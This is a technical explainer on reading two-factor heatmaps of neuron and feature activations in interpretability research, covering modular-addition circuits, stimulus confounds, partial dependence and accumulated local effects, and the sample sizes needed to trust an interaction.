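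Each product gives a lattice, in which bright and dark cells alternate along both axes. The difference between the products gives diagonals, with a 1 wherever a + b is a multiple of 4. A network can therefore compute a sum from units whose heatmaps all show lattices, if a later component adds and subtracts the units' outputs. A researcher who looked only for units with diagonal heatmaps might miss the calculation.

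More than one algorithm can produce waves in a heatmap. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reports earlier evidence that different training settings produce different circuits for the same task. Networks without attention also used many more frequencies than transformers.

### Rules or waves?

Two later accounts of addition in general language models seem at first to disagree. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that models use a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each favour some answers, rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) concluded that models rotate numbers on circles, much as the small networks do.

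Nikankin and colleagues analysed four open models and plotted the activations of important neurons against both operands. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. One neuron in layer 24 responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of answers in that range. Other neurons responded to a single operand and seemed to pass information to later layers.

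They then classified the neurons automatically. For each neuron, they listed the prompts it responded to most strongly and compared them with the prompts a proposed rule would select. An overlap above 0.6 counted as a match, and 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation matched at least one rule. This threshold is fairly lenient, since a neuron can match a rule and still respond to many prompts outside it. People also devised the rules by looking at the heatmaps, so the rules describe the neurons' behaviour without explaining how the model represents the numbers.

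Kantamneni and Tegmark first studied how the open model GPT-J represents the numbers from 0 to 360. They found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in its activations, then added a wave with a period of 100 and a straight line for the number's size. They call the result a generalised helix. It describes each number with nine values: the number itself and a sine and cosine for each of the four periods.

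To test whether the model uses the helix, they ran a prompt with the wrong first operand and replaced that operand's activation with the helix fit for the correct operand. At the best layer, this raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21, while substituting the complete activation raised it by 8.34. A fit with nine general-purpose dimensions raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial fit by 3.09. The helix therefore captured most of what the model needed for addition. It did worse than the general-purpose fit on three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, so the model's representation of numbers probably has further structure.

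At the equals sign, a helix for a + b fitted the activations, at some layers better than a general-purpose fit with 27 dimensions. Kantamneni and Tegmark took this as compelling evidence for the rotation method. It is good evidence about how the model represents the sum, but weaker evidence about how the model computed it, because a set of lookup-table units could also write its results as a helix.

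The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. Both describe partial calculations that run in parallel and involve the last digit and the approximate size. A wave with a period of 10 carries information about the last digit, while the straight line and the wave with a period of 100 carry information about size.

One heatmap can easily fit both accounts. Take the rule "the number ends in 6" and build it from waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 plus a constant, using the weights that the Fourier transform of the rule gives:

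| Last digit | 6 | 5 or 7 | 4 or 8 | 3 or 9 | 2 or 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the waves | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.10 | −0.22 | 0.10 | 0 |

There are too few waves to give exactly 1 for a 6 and 0 for everything else, but a threshold of 0.4 selects only the 6. A "_6 + _9" unit can be built the same way. Adding the waves for both operands gives 1.2 when the last digits are 6 and 9 and at most 0.82 otherwise, so a threshold of 1 produces the lattice exactly.

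The Fourier account is supported by two findings: a few waves reproduce much of the operand plot, and the model's answer depends on them. A good fit alone would not be enough, because any complete operand plot can be reproduced with enough waves. Ameisen and colleagues point to units that the account doesn't explain well, such as those for sums that begin with 9 or 95. They also warn that their transcoder units may not be the simplest way to divide up the calculation. The transcoder's training rewards units that are rarely active, which probably favours separate dots and blocks over smooth waves.

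*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* shows how much the choice of unit can matter. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained transcoders on the small model GPT-2 and gave the model sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier work had found neurons that together promote years after the input year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire drew a heatmap of input year against output year for each transcoder unit. One influential unit promoted years above 12 whatever the input year, so it could favour 62 as the end of a war that began in 90.

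Part of what Goodfire calls puzzling follows from the measure. Each cell is the unit's activation for the input year multiplied by a fixed weight for the output year, so every row is a multiple of the same list of weights. The boundary between promoted and suppressed years therefore can't move as the input changes. A single neuron has the same limitation if we consider only its direct effect on the output. Comparing years across the whole range therefore requires several units, each active for different input years.

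### The same neurons for months and hours

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Goodfire, connects the two accounts at the level of single neurons. It studies Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary addition and on questions such as "What month is six months after August?" To answer that question, the model treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. It does not add months by turning a circle, although earlier research had shown that it represents months on a circle with a period of 12.

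They identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, that write to the part of the activation that holds the sum. Calculations with months used 16 of these neurons, those with weekdays used 15, and those with hours used almost all of them. Setting all 28 to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting every other neuron in the layer to zero reduced it only to 86%. The drop to 86% came mostly from sums of two large numbers, so the set may lack some neurons that track size.

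Feucht and colleagues drew separate heatmaps for the two weighted sums that each Llama neuron multiplies, called the gate and the up projection. In one neuron, on questions about hours, the gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, which gives horizontal stripes. The up projection responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5, which gives vertical stripes. Multiplying the two responses gives a lattice. The neuron therefore responds to one of the combinations whose sum leaves a remainder of 1, such as 15 + 6 = 21. Other neurons with the same period respond to other combinations, and their outputs add up to a vector that points to the right remainder.

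By their measure, 17 of the 28 neurons showed this division for hours. In the other 11, both projections responded to both numbers. For ordinary addition, all 28 were mixed, possibly because the model had already begun to combine the operands. Just before this layer, Feucht and colleagues could replace one number without disturbing the other in at least 93% of cases for months, weekdays and hours, but in only 62% to 64% for addition.

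The parallelogram constraint doesn't apply to neurons that multiply, such as Llama's, so diagonals in their heatmaps are weaker evidence of an earlier step than diagonals in a transcoder unit's heatmap. Some of these neurons satisfy the constraint anyway. One of the two parity neurons that Feucht and colleagues describe responds only to even plus even. A neuron for "the sum is even" would also respond to odd plus odd, which is impossible with a single threshold on separate contributions.

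According to Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a model adding 6 and 8 separately computes the sum's remainder after division by 2 (0), by 5 (4) and by 10 (4). Neurons with longer periods help to distinguish 14 from 4 or 24, and neurons with short periods sharpen the answer. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only the two parity neurons, probability moved from the right month to its neighbours.

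This supports the Fourier account of how the model represents the sum, since each cluster of neurons writes to waves with its own period. It also supports part of the heuristics account, because many individual neurons respond to simple combinations of remainders. However, Feucht and colleagues had to make the waves ten times their usual size to steer the answer, which suggests that later layers also use other information. They studied only one model and did not work out how it converts 14 to February.

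The range of levels also limits what these heatmaps can show. A neuron with a period of 10 responds to both 06:00 and 16:00, which is clear on a grid with 24 hours. The months contain only two pairs that are 10 apart, and the weekdays contain none, so nobody could identify the period from the weekday axis alone.

### Contours of equal response

A contour joins cells with the same activation, like a height line on a map. *Understanding neurons using response geometry* explains that if a unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, its contours are straight and parallel. Applying a ReLU or an S-shaped function to the sum can change the contours' spacing or flatten an area, but it can't bend them, because inputs with equal sums still get equal outputs.

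For two factors, straight parallel contours mean that the response has the form

y(a, b) = φ(αa + βb)

where α and β are fixed weights and φ can be any function. Equal weights give the diagonals of an operand plot. If either weight is zero, the contours are horizontal or vertical.

Straight contours don't show how many steps the calculation took. A unit that responds to the sum 95 has straight contours, but φ rises and then falls, so one threshold can't produce this response. A unit that responds to every sum above 92 also has straight contours, but its φ never falls, so one threshold is enough.

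Bent contours mean that the response doesn't depend on a single weighted sum of the factors as plotted. *Understanding neurons using response geometry* distinguishes two kinds of bend in slices through image space where one axis is the unit's preferred image. If the contours bend away from the origin, the response weakens as other content mixes with the preferred image, so the unit is more selective than a weighted sum. If they bend towards the origin, the unit can tolerate some change, such as a shift in the position of an edge.

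These interpretations need care when applied to text, because the axes of a template grid have no fixed scale inside the network. Suppose a danger probe depends only on the daily dose, which is the total dose divided by the number of days. Its contours, plotted against total dose and days, are straight lines that fan out from the origin. On logarithmic axes they become parallel, because the response depends on a weighted sum of the logarithms. Other axis spacings are therefore worth trying before concluding from bent or fanned contours that a network combined two factors in a complicated way.

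An additive preactivation can also produce a closed contour, such as the edge of a block. If one term is highest when a is near 36 and another is highest when b is near 60, their sum peaks near (36, 60), and the contours around that peak are closed. A bent contour therefore does not by itself show that the preactivation contains an interaction.

### Factors without a complete, ordered scale

Few templates outside arithmetic allow a complete grid, and even the operand plots are complete for only one template. Lindsey and colleagues found the "_6 + _9" unit active in astronomical tables and in academic citations, including one to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the volume's year of publication is 1959 + 36, or 1995. The operand plot describes this unit correctly, but nobody could have predicted from it that the unit would respond to a journal reference.

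Weekdays have an order but no agreed starting number. When Feucht and colleagues transferred the sum from a weekday question into an addition prompt, the answers were consistently too high by 4, as though Monday were 5 instead of 1. In another experiment, they got the best results by counting Saturday as 0. They say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. A wrong starting number shifts a diagonal without bending it or changing its slope, so the diagonal's direction is more reliable than its position.

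Many factors, such as drug names or occupations, have no natural order. Their rows can go in any sequence, so diagonals, bands, blocks and contours mean nothing by themselves. Sorting the rows and columns by their averages doesn't help, because it tends to gather the bright cells in one corner even when the readings are only noise. The sequence doesn't affect main effects, residuals, singular values or the test that compares the active columns of two rows.

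That test needs only two levels of each factor. Suppose a thresholded unit responds to danger in these four situations:

| | Insulin given | Insulin withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Blood sugar very low | active | inactive |
| Blood sugar very high | inactive | active |

This arrangement matches the table for the sum 95, so something earlier must have combined blood sugar and insulin, unless attention or normalisation changed between the prompts.

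## How can the choice of inputs create or hide an interaction?

An interaction in a grid can come from the inputs, because changing one property of a picture or text often changes another that the researcher did not mean to vary. In 2020, researchers found a clear case of this in InceptionV1, an older network that classifies photographs. One of its layers contains ten neurons that respond to curves, each most strongly to curves at a particular orientation. Photographs aren't labelled with the orientation and radius of every curve in them, so the researchers drew their own curves, varied both orientation and curvature, and plotted each neuron's response as a heatmap.

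### A triangle that comes from the stimuli

The drawings excited the neurons strongly, in some cases by 24 standard deviations more than the average photograph did. The heatmaps showed that orientation and curvature interacted. They contained triangles because a neuron responded to gently curved lines only near its preferred orientation, but to strongly curved lines over a much wider range of orientations.

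The researchers traced the triangles to the geometry of the drawings. A strongly curved line contains more orientations than a gently curved one, and a circle contains all of them. Suppose a hypothetical detector responds whenever any part of a line runs in one preferred direction. An arc that bends through 60° covers every direction within 30° of the direction at its middle. The table gives the detector's response to arcs turned away from the preferred direction by different amounts.

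| Total bend | −40° | −20° | 0° | 20° | 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 60° | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100° | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The interaction in this grid is real, because turning the arc by 40° switches off the response to a slight bend but not to a large one. But the detector never measures curvature. It applies the same check to every arc, and the triangle appears because arcs with more bend pass that check more often. It would therefore be wrong to infer from the heatmap that the detector combines an orientation signal with a curvature signal.

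To test whether the neurons respond to any shape with the right orientation, the researchers replaced the curves with angles, each with two straight sides meeting at a corner. An angle contains only two directions, however sharp it is. If the triangles came from the range of directions in a curve, angles should produce two thin lines in the heatmap instead of a filled triangle, and they did. Along each line, one side of the angle matched the neuron's preferred direction. The response was strongest where the two lines met. When the researchers rounded off the corner in steps, the space between the lines filled in and the strongest response grew. This growing peak, unlike the width of the triangle, is evidence that these neurons prefer curves to corners.

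In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the network's weights how it builds the curve neurons, then built artificial ones by hand. The artificial neurons responded much as the natural ones did across a range of radii and orientations. Matching triangles would be weak evidence on their own, since almost any detector with a preferred orientation should produce a triangle. The evidence for how the neurons combine their inputs comes mainly from the weights.

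### Gaps between the levels

The triangles also had thin wisps, where a barely visible change in orientation or curvature changed the response by several standard deviations. The researchers took the wisps as a sign that the neurons are fragile. A coarse grid could easily miss a wisp. If one grid point landed on it, the heatmap would show a whole square of strong response, though the true region is much thinner.

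A coarse grid can also make a diagonal slope the wrong way. Suppose a unit responds whenever a + b ends in 5, and a researcher tests a at 0, 9, 18 and 27 and b at every whole number from 0 to 9. The unit is active at 0 + 5, 9 + 6, 18 + 7 and 27 + 8. In a heatmap with a on the rows and b on the columns, the active cell moves one column to the right with each row down, as it would for a unit that tracks the difference between the numbers.

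Adding a small dense patch to a coarse grid would show the true direction of the diagonal. A 10 × 10 block of consecutive numbers takes 100 runs, compared with 10,000 for every pair from 0 to 99. Shifting all the levels slightly and rerunning the coarse grid is another good check, since a narrow feature that filled one cell will probably disappear or move.

### Slots that change more than their own words

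The curve problem also occurs in text. Many tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, group digits in threes, so "999" may be a single token while "1,000" is three ("1", the comma and "000"). Raising a dose from 999 to 1,000 mg then hardly changes its meaning but makes the prompt two tokens longer.

In a one-factor sweep, this produces a false step, and adding a second number can turn that step into a false interaction. The readings below come from an invented probe that responds only to prompt length.

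| | 999 mg | 1,000 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Walked 999 steps | 20 tokens, reading 5 | 22 tokens, reading 3 |
| Walked 1,000 steps | 22 tokens, reading 3 | 24 tokens, reading 2 |

The difference of differences is 2 − 3 − 3 + 5 = 1. As with the curved response scales discussed earlier, the result would be zero if the reading fell by the same amount with every extra token. A simple programming mistake can also make it nonzero. If the researcher reads the probe at the 15th token instead of at a particular word, the word being read can change as the numbers get longer.

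Choosing levels with the same number of digits usually avoids this problem. When that isn't possible, the researcher can plot the number of tokens in each cell as a second heatmap without running the model.

Inserting a phrase to vary a factor also lengthens the input, which can hide part of an interaction. Suppose that raising a dose from 500 to 4,000 mg raises a danger reading by 4 in a short sentence about a patient, and by 6 when the sentence includes "who has had liver disease since 2015". This suggests an interaction of 2. But the extra words also separate the dose from the rest of the sentence, which might weaken its effect. A neutral phrase of about the same length, such as "who has had a bicycle since 2015", can test for this. If the rise with the bicycle phrase is only 3, the interaction between dose and liver disease is better estimated as 6 − 3 = 3, so the added length had hidden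 a third of it.

The hardest case to notice is when two slots in a template together imply a third fact. For example, the two years in "Anna was born in {year}, and this photo of her is from {year}" imply her age in the photo.

| | Photo from 1950 | Photo from 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Born in 1940 | 10 years old | 50 years old |
| Born in 1980 | not yet born | 10 years old |

A probe for childhood should respond to both ten-year-olds and not to the fifty-year-old, so its heatmap will probably show a strong interaction between the two years. The network must have computed Anna's age somewhere, but the probe may depend only on that age. If so, a one-factor sweep over prompts that state her age directly would describe the probe better than the grid. Similarly, if both slots use the same list of cities, the prompts on the diagonal name the same city twice, and the network may be responding to the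 repetition.

### Cells that the model has rarely met

The photo of Anna thirty years before her birth is an impossible cell. Statisticians create such cells when they study a model of tabular data by shuffling one column and leaving the others alone. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. A model has to extrapolate to such cases, which makes explanations based on them unreliable.

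A rare cell can still be a good one. The three-year-old on 1,000 mg of paracetamol is also unusual, but the sentence has a clear meaning, and a model can draw on what it has learned about children and overdoses. No such knowledge determines what the reading should be for Anna's impossible photo.

One odd cell can distort the analysis of the whole grid. In this invented example, only the bottom right cell is implausible.

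| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| High | 3 | 4 | 9 |

The other eight cells are exactly additive and predict a 5 in the corner, so the entire interaction comes from the extra 4 there. Mean-centring spreads that 4 across the grid, leaving residuals of 1.78 in the corner, −0.89 in each of the other cells in its row and column, and 0.44 in each of the remaining four. The residual heatmap then seems to show a pattern across the grid. Fitting the additive model to the eight plausible cells and comparing its prediction with the ninth shows that the interaction is only in the corner.

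The best-known method with this problem is partial dependence, which Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, proposed as a way to see how a predictive model uses its inputs. Suppose a model predicts a risk for each of 1,000 patients from their age, dose and medical history. To find the partial dependence at 500 mg, the researcher sets everyone's dose to 500 mg, leaves the rest of each record alone and averages the 1,000 predictions. Repeating this at other doses gives a curve. For two inputs, the same procedure gives a heatmap:

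PD(a, b) = (1/N) Σ F(a, b, restᵢ)

Here restᵢ is everything else in patient i's record. The H-statistic described earlier uses these averages. A template grid averaged over several templates has the same form, with templates in place of patients.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, object that such methods break the dependence between inputs. If a model uses both sex and pregnancy as inputs, for example, shuffling pregnancy means evaluating pregnant men as often as pregnant women. In one of their simulations, the outcome was x₁ plus a little noise, and x₂ had no effect. The two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, so hardly any data combined a high x₁ with a low x₂ or the reverse. They trained 100 random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Where there were data, the contours of the forests' predictions were roughly vertical, as they should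 be when only x₁ matters. In the two nearly empty corners, the contours slanted, as though x₂ also had an effect. A heatmap of these forests would show an interaction that the data do not contain.

When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 small neural networks on the same kind of data, the errors took a different form, with predictions varying more from one network to the next as the inputs moved away from the data. This suggests checking a striking corner of a heatmap by running the same cells on another model. If the two models' results match across most of the grid but not in that corner, the corner probably reflects how each model extrapolates.

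The objection is weaker in interpretability than in statistics. Hooker and Mentch wanted to recover the relationship in the data, so an extrapolated prediction was an error. A researcher who studies a network wants to know what the network does, including how it responds to an impossible prompt. But it would be a mistake to treat that response as evidence of how the network handles the texts it usually receives.

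### Accumulated local effects

Averaging only over natural cases can avoid impossible ones, for example by sorting real sentences by dose and plotting the mean reading. As Friedman pointed out, such a curve also includes the effects of anything associated with the chosen input. If the sentences with larger doses are mostly about adults, the curve for dose partly reflects the effect of age.

*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016; journal version with Jingyu Zhu, 2020) proposed accumulated local effects to solve both problems. The method divides an input's range into short intervals. For each real case in an interval, it measures how much the model's output changes when that input moves from the bottom of the interval to the top and the other inputs stay fixed. It averages these changes within each interval, then adds up the averages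 from one end of the range to the other. Each case moves only a short distance, so the model seldom extrapolates far. Each change compares a case with itself, so the effects of its other inputs cancel out unless they interact with the input being moved.

For two inputs, the method lays a grid over the data. For each case, it computes the model's output with the two inputs set to their values at each of the four corners of the case's cell. The difference of differences among these four outputs is the quantity I from before, computed on a small rectangle. The method then averages I within each cell, adds up the averages across cells and removes the main effects to produce an interaction heatmap. Apley leaves empty cells black.

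Apley tested accumulated effects on data in which the outcome was x₁ + x₂² plus noise and the two inputs were almost equal. Over 50 repetitions with small neural networks, the accumulated effects were always close to the true ones, while the partial dependence curves were often too inaccurate to be useful. But for a model that predicted high income from census records of 30,162 people, the two methods gave nearly identical plots. The interaction plot took 15 seconds with accumulated effects and 35 minutes with partial dependence.

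The census example also shows how a residual heatmap can mislead. As working hours rose from 35 to 80 a week, the interaction term for 75-year-olds fell by 0.5 on the log-odds scale. But after Apley added the main effect of hours back in, the total rose by about 0.6, so longer hours still raised their predicted chance of a high income. The interaction term fell only because the increase was smaller for them than for people in general.

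*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) applies the method to ranking inputs by importance, because the older measures often disagree drastically when inputs are correlated.

For prompts, a researcher could collect real sentences that mention an age and a dose, move each number slightly up and down, and run the four combinations. Averaging I over sentences with similar ages and doses would give a local interaction, and every prompt would stay close to something a person wrote. But drug names and occupations can't be changed in small steps, and even a small change in a number can add a token. The method also can't be used where no natural sentences exist, which may be true of the three-year-old on 1,000 mg.

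Running the complete grid and marking the doubtful cells is usually more practical. A language model's probability for the words in the slots is a rough guide to which cells are doubtful, though it will also flag some that are rare but meaningful. Computing the interaction with and without the marked cells shows how much the interaction depends on them.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

Using several templates protects against the quirks of any one of them, but averaging their curves can hide an effect completely. In an invented example, a danger probe is run on prompts about people who have not eaten for some time. A long fast is dangerous for a lost hiker but makes a patient who is about to have an anaesthetic safer. If the probe's readings rise with fasting time in the hiker template and fall by the same amount in the patient template, the averaged curve is flat.

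| Hours since last meal | 2 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost hiker | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Patient before surgery | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The average is flat, although the probe responds to the fast in both templates, because fasting interacts with the template and averaging hides the interaction. Friedman wrote that an averaged curve is a useful summary only if the plotted input's effect does not depend too strongly on the other inputs. He suggested also plotting the curve for a few randomly chosen settings of those inputs.

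*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) plots a separate curve for each case, called an individual conditional expectation curve. The partial dependence curve is the average of these curves. In a simulation with 1,000 cases, the outcome had a slope of 5 in x₂ when x₃ was positive and −5 when x₃ was negative. The fitted model's partial dependence curve was almost flat, but the individual curves formed two clear groups, one rising and one falling.

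They found the same thing in a model of 156 people with depression from a clinical trial, who had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. On average, the treatment made no difference to the model's predictions, but switching an individual from therapy to the drug changed the predicted score by up to 3 points in either direction on a standard symptom scale, a clinically important amount. The model generally predicted that married people would do better with therapy and unmarried people with the drug.

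The equivalent for a prompt sweep is a plot with one line per template. If the lines start at very different heights, subtracting each line's first value makes it easier to see whether they are parallel. Goldstein and colleagues call this centring.

Goldstein and colleagues also put a dot on each curve at the case's actual value, to show where the model was extrapolating. In a model of white wine ratings, the predicted score for many wines with little alcohol fell as pH increased, then rose again. The rising part had no dots, so no wine in the data supported it. A researcher who starts from real sentences can mark each sentence's original number in the same way. Hooker and Mentch prefer to draw each curve as a solid line only over the range that the data support.

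As with curves, averaging heatmaps over templates can hide an interaction. If one template has an interaction of 2 and another has one of −2, the residual heatmap of their average is blank. Drawing a small heatmap for each template, or listing each template's value of I, would show both interactions.

Averaging grids can create an interaction only if some of them are incomplete, because the average of complete additive grids is additive. Suppose one template gives 0 in all four cells and another gives 4 in all four, so neither factor has any effect. The average is 2 in every cell. If the researcher drops the first template from one cell because that prompt sounded implausible, the average there rises to 4 and an interaction of 2 appears. Computing I within each template that has all four cells and then averaging the results is safer.

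### Every heatmap is a slice

A two-factor heatmap fixes every property of the input except the two it varies. In *Beyond Pixels*, for example, Elumalai, Bashiri and colleagues (2025) used a network that predicts the responses of neurons in V4, part of the monkey visual cortex. For one model neuron, they found a three-dimensional shape that excited it strongly, then drew one heatmap of the neuron's response as they rotated the shape and another as they moved the light. The neuron tolerated moderate rotations and preferred light from near the front.

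The two heatmaps cannot show whether the best direction for the light changes as the shape turns, because the light stayed fixed in the first and the shape in the second. Testing this requires varying four angles together, two for the direction of view and two for the direction of light. With ten levels of each angle, two separate heatmaps take 200 runs, and the complete grid takes 10,000. A smaller test repeats four informative cells from one heatmap at another setting of the other two angles. If the value of I changes a lot, the original heatmap describes only the setting at which it was made.

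A property can still affect the results when the prompt leaves it out. For example, a sentence that gives a dose of paracetamol without mentioning body weight may produce the reading that suits an adult of ordinary size. The heatmap then shows the results for only that weight, even though the prompt doesn't state it.

The range of levels also limits what a heatmap can show. Suppose the response is a × b, and two researchers each run a 2 × 2 grid.

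| Levels of both factors | Four readings | Average effect of a | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 25, 30, 30, 36 | 5.5 | 1 |
| 0 and 10 | 0, 0, 0, 100 | 50 | 100 |

Both grids follow the same rule, but the interaction is less than a fifth of the average effect in the narrow grid and twice the average effect in the wide one. With a little noise, a researcher using the narrow grid would probably report that the factors are additive.

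Friedman's paper gives a real example, a model that predicts the titanium content of 13,317 garnets from the other chemicals in them. When either gallium or zirconium was at its lowest, the other made very little difference to the prediction. As one increased, the effect of the other grew. A grid confined to garnets low in both elements would have looked nearly flat and hidden a strong interaction between the two most influential inputs.

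The paracetamol grid has the same weakness if its ages are 20, 40 and 60, since the usual dose is much the same for all three. Adding age 3 could reveal the interaction. But wider ranges also bring more implausible cells, because the corners combine the most extreme levels. A row for small children is worth that risk, but a column for 50,000 mg probably isn't, since hardly any text describes anyone taking that much.

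## How many runs does it take to trust an interaction?

A trained network gives the same activation every time it runs on the same prompt, apart from tiny differences in how the hardware rounds and orders its sums, so running one prompt a hundred times adds no information. The uncertainty in a grid comes mainly from the wording of its prompts. Another sentence with the same age and dose would have given a different reading, and the researcher usually wants a conclusion about age and dose rather than about one sentence.

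### Templates are the unit of replication

To measure this uncertainty, a researcher can run the grid in several templates, compute the difference of differences I in each, and see how much it varies. Suppose five templates give values of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.22, so the standard error of the mean is 1.22/√5 = 0.55. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for the small number of templates, runs from 0.5 to 3.5.

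If the researcher ran every prompt ten times and treated the resulting 50 values of I as independent, the interval would narrow to between 1.7 and 2.3, but the extra precision would be false because 45 of the 50 values would be copies.

Paraphrases can create a milder version of this problem. Ten paraphrases of a sentence about a hospital patient show whether the interaction persists when the sentence is reworded, but not whether it appears in a text message to a friend. If the templates are grouped like this, it is safer to average I within each scenario and then count scenarios.

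Repeating a prompt does help when the researcher measures something about text the model writes, because models usually choose each token partly at random. With T templates and r samples per prompt, the squared standard error of the average I is

σ_w²/T + σ_s²/(Tr)

where σ_w is the standard deviation of I between templates, and σ_s is the standard deviation that random sampling adds to one estimate of I. If both are 2, ten templates with ten samples per prompt give a standard error of 0.66. A hundred templates with one sample per prompt take the same number of runs and give 0.28.

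### Where the factor of 16 comes from

Suppose a 2 × 2 grid has N independent runs, divided equally among its cells, and the readings within each cell have a standard deviation of σ. The mean of n runs has a variance of σ²/n. The main effect of dose is the mean of the N/2 runs with the large dose minus the mean of the N/2 runs with the small dose, so its variance is

σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N

and its standard error is 2σ/√N. The difference of differences combines four means of N/4 runs each. Its variance is 4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N, and its standard error is 4σ/√N, twice as large.

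The statistician Andrew Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, assumes that the interaction is half as large as the main effect. Its standard error is also twice as large, so its ratio of estimate to error is a quarter of the main effect's. Since errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, the interaction needs 4² = 16 times as many runs to reach the same ratio.

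The factor depends heavily on that assumption. For a main effect of size M and an interaction of size I, it is (2M/I)². The first three rows below use examples from Gelman's 2023 post, which has the same title followed by "explained". The last row follows from the formula.

| Effect of the first factor at the two levels of the second | Main effect | Interaction | Runs needed, compared with the main effect |
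|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 25 | 20 | 10 | 16 times as many |
| 10 and 30 | 20 | 20 | 4 times as many |
| 0 and 40 | 20 | 40 | The same number |
| −20 and 60 | 20 | 80 | A quarter as many |

Gelman had psychology and medicine in mind, where a treatment often works somewhat better in one group than in another. A unit that responds only when two conditions are both met belongs in the third row, and a strong crossover in the fourth. The factor of 16 is therefore too high for many of the interactions that interest interpretability researchers, but it is about right for a probe whose response to dose is slightly steeper for children than for adults.

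Running too few prompts also exaggerates the interactions a researcher finds. If an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting the main effect at the usual 5% level, the true main effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero. An interaction half as large, estimated with twice the standard error, is 0.7 standard errors from zero, and the experiment has about a 10% chance of detecting it. Gelman simulated such experiments and found that the significant estimates of the interaction averaged 2.4 standard errors, more than three times the true value.

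These formulas treat every run as independent. When each template is run in all four cells, anything that raises its results equally in every cell cancels out of both effects, and the spread of each effect across templates gives its standard error directly. The interaction's standard error may then be more or less than twice the main effect's, depending on how much each effect varies with the wording.

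A common mistake is to test the effect of dose separately in each row and claim an interaction if only one result is significant. The blog Data Colada lists this among the likely reasons why so many small studies of interactions seem to find them. If the effect of dose is 2.5 for children and 1.5 for adults, each with a standard error of 1, only the first is significant. But the difference between the two effects is 1, with a standard error of 1.4, so there is hardly any evidence of an interaction.

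### Why Fisher and Yates promised equal precision

Fisher wrote that a factorial experiment measures interactions "with the same precision" as the effects of single ingredients. This agrees with the calculation above if the interaction is defined as half the difference of differences, which halves its standard error from 4σ/√N to 2σ/√N. Walwyn and colleagues explain that Yates chose this definition partly so that the precision would be equal.

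The answer depends on how the two levels are coded. Gelman simulated 1,000 data points with σ = 10 and fitted the same regression with three different codings. The last row follows from Yates's definition.

| Coding | Standard error of main effect | Standard error of interaction |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| −1 and 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Yates's half-difference | 0.63 | 0.63 |

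None of these codings makes an interaction easier to detect, because the estimate and its error change by the same factor. An interaction "half as large as the main effect" is only a quarter as large in Yates's units, where the two errors are equal, so it still needs 4² = 16 times the runs. With 0 and 1 coding, the "main effect" has a larger error because it is the effect of one factor when the other is at zero, which uses only half the data.

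The statistician Jerzy Neyman objected to factorial experiments in 1935. He argued that experimenters want to know the effect of factor A at a particular level of factor B, and that two-factor interactions were "practically undetectable" in experiments of the usual size, so an experimenter could miss a real interaction, report only the main effects and give bad advice. Yates replied that only factorial experiments can reveal an interaction, and that researchers identify interactions over a series of experiments rather than from one. He later criticized people who vary one factor and guess the best levels of the others.

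Neyman and Yates both made valid points. Neyman's warning applies to anyone who tests for an interaction, finds p = 0.2 and describes the grid as additive. Reporting I with its confidence interval avoids this mistake, because a wide interval shows that the data were insufficient to decide whether the factors interact. Yates's series of experiments is also much quicker to run on a language model than on a field of wheat, since a new template takes minutes rather than a growing season.

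### Searching thousands of features

A researcher with a sparse dictionary can draw a heatmap for every unit and look for striking ones. Suppose 10,000 independent units have no interaction between age and dose. About 500 will still appear to have one at the 5% level. The largest estimate will typically be about 4 standard errors from zero, which would be convincing if it came from the only unit tested.

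Searching over factors causes the same problem. A researcher whose dose sweep gives a flat line may be tempted to add age, then the time of day, then the patient's occupation, until the dose seems to matter at some level of one of these factors. Gelman calls interactions the "escape valve" of weak research. In one of his examples, the claim that the size of men's arms affects their political attitudes depended on an interaction with their parents' socioeconomic status.

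As with the probes in a one-factor sweep, the simplest protection is to test the chosen units on new templates. This also leaves far fewer tests to correct for. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.000005 for 10,000 units but 0.0025 for the 20 most promising ones.

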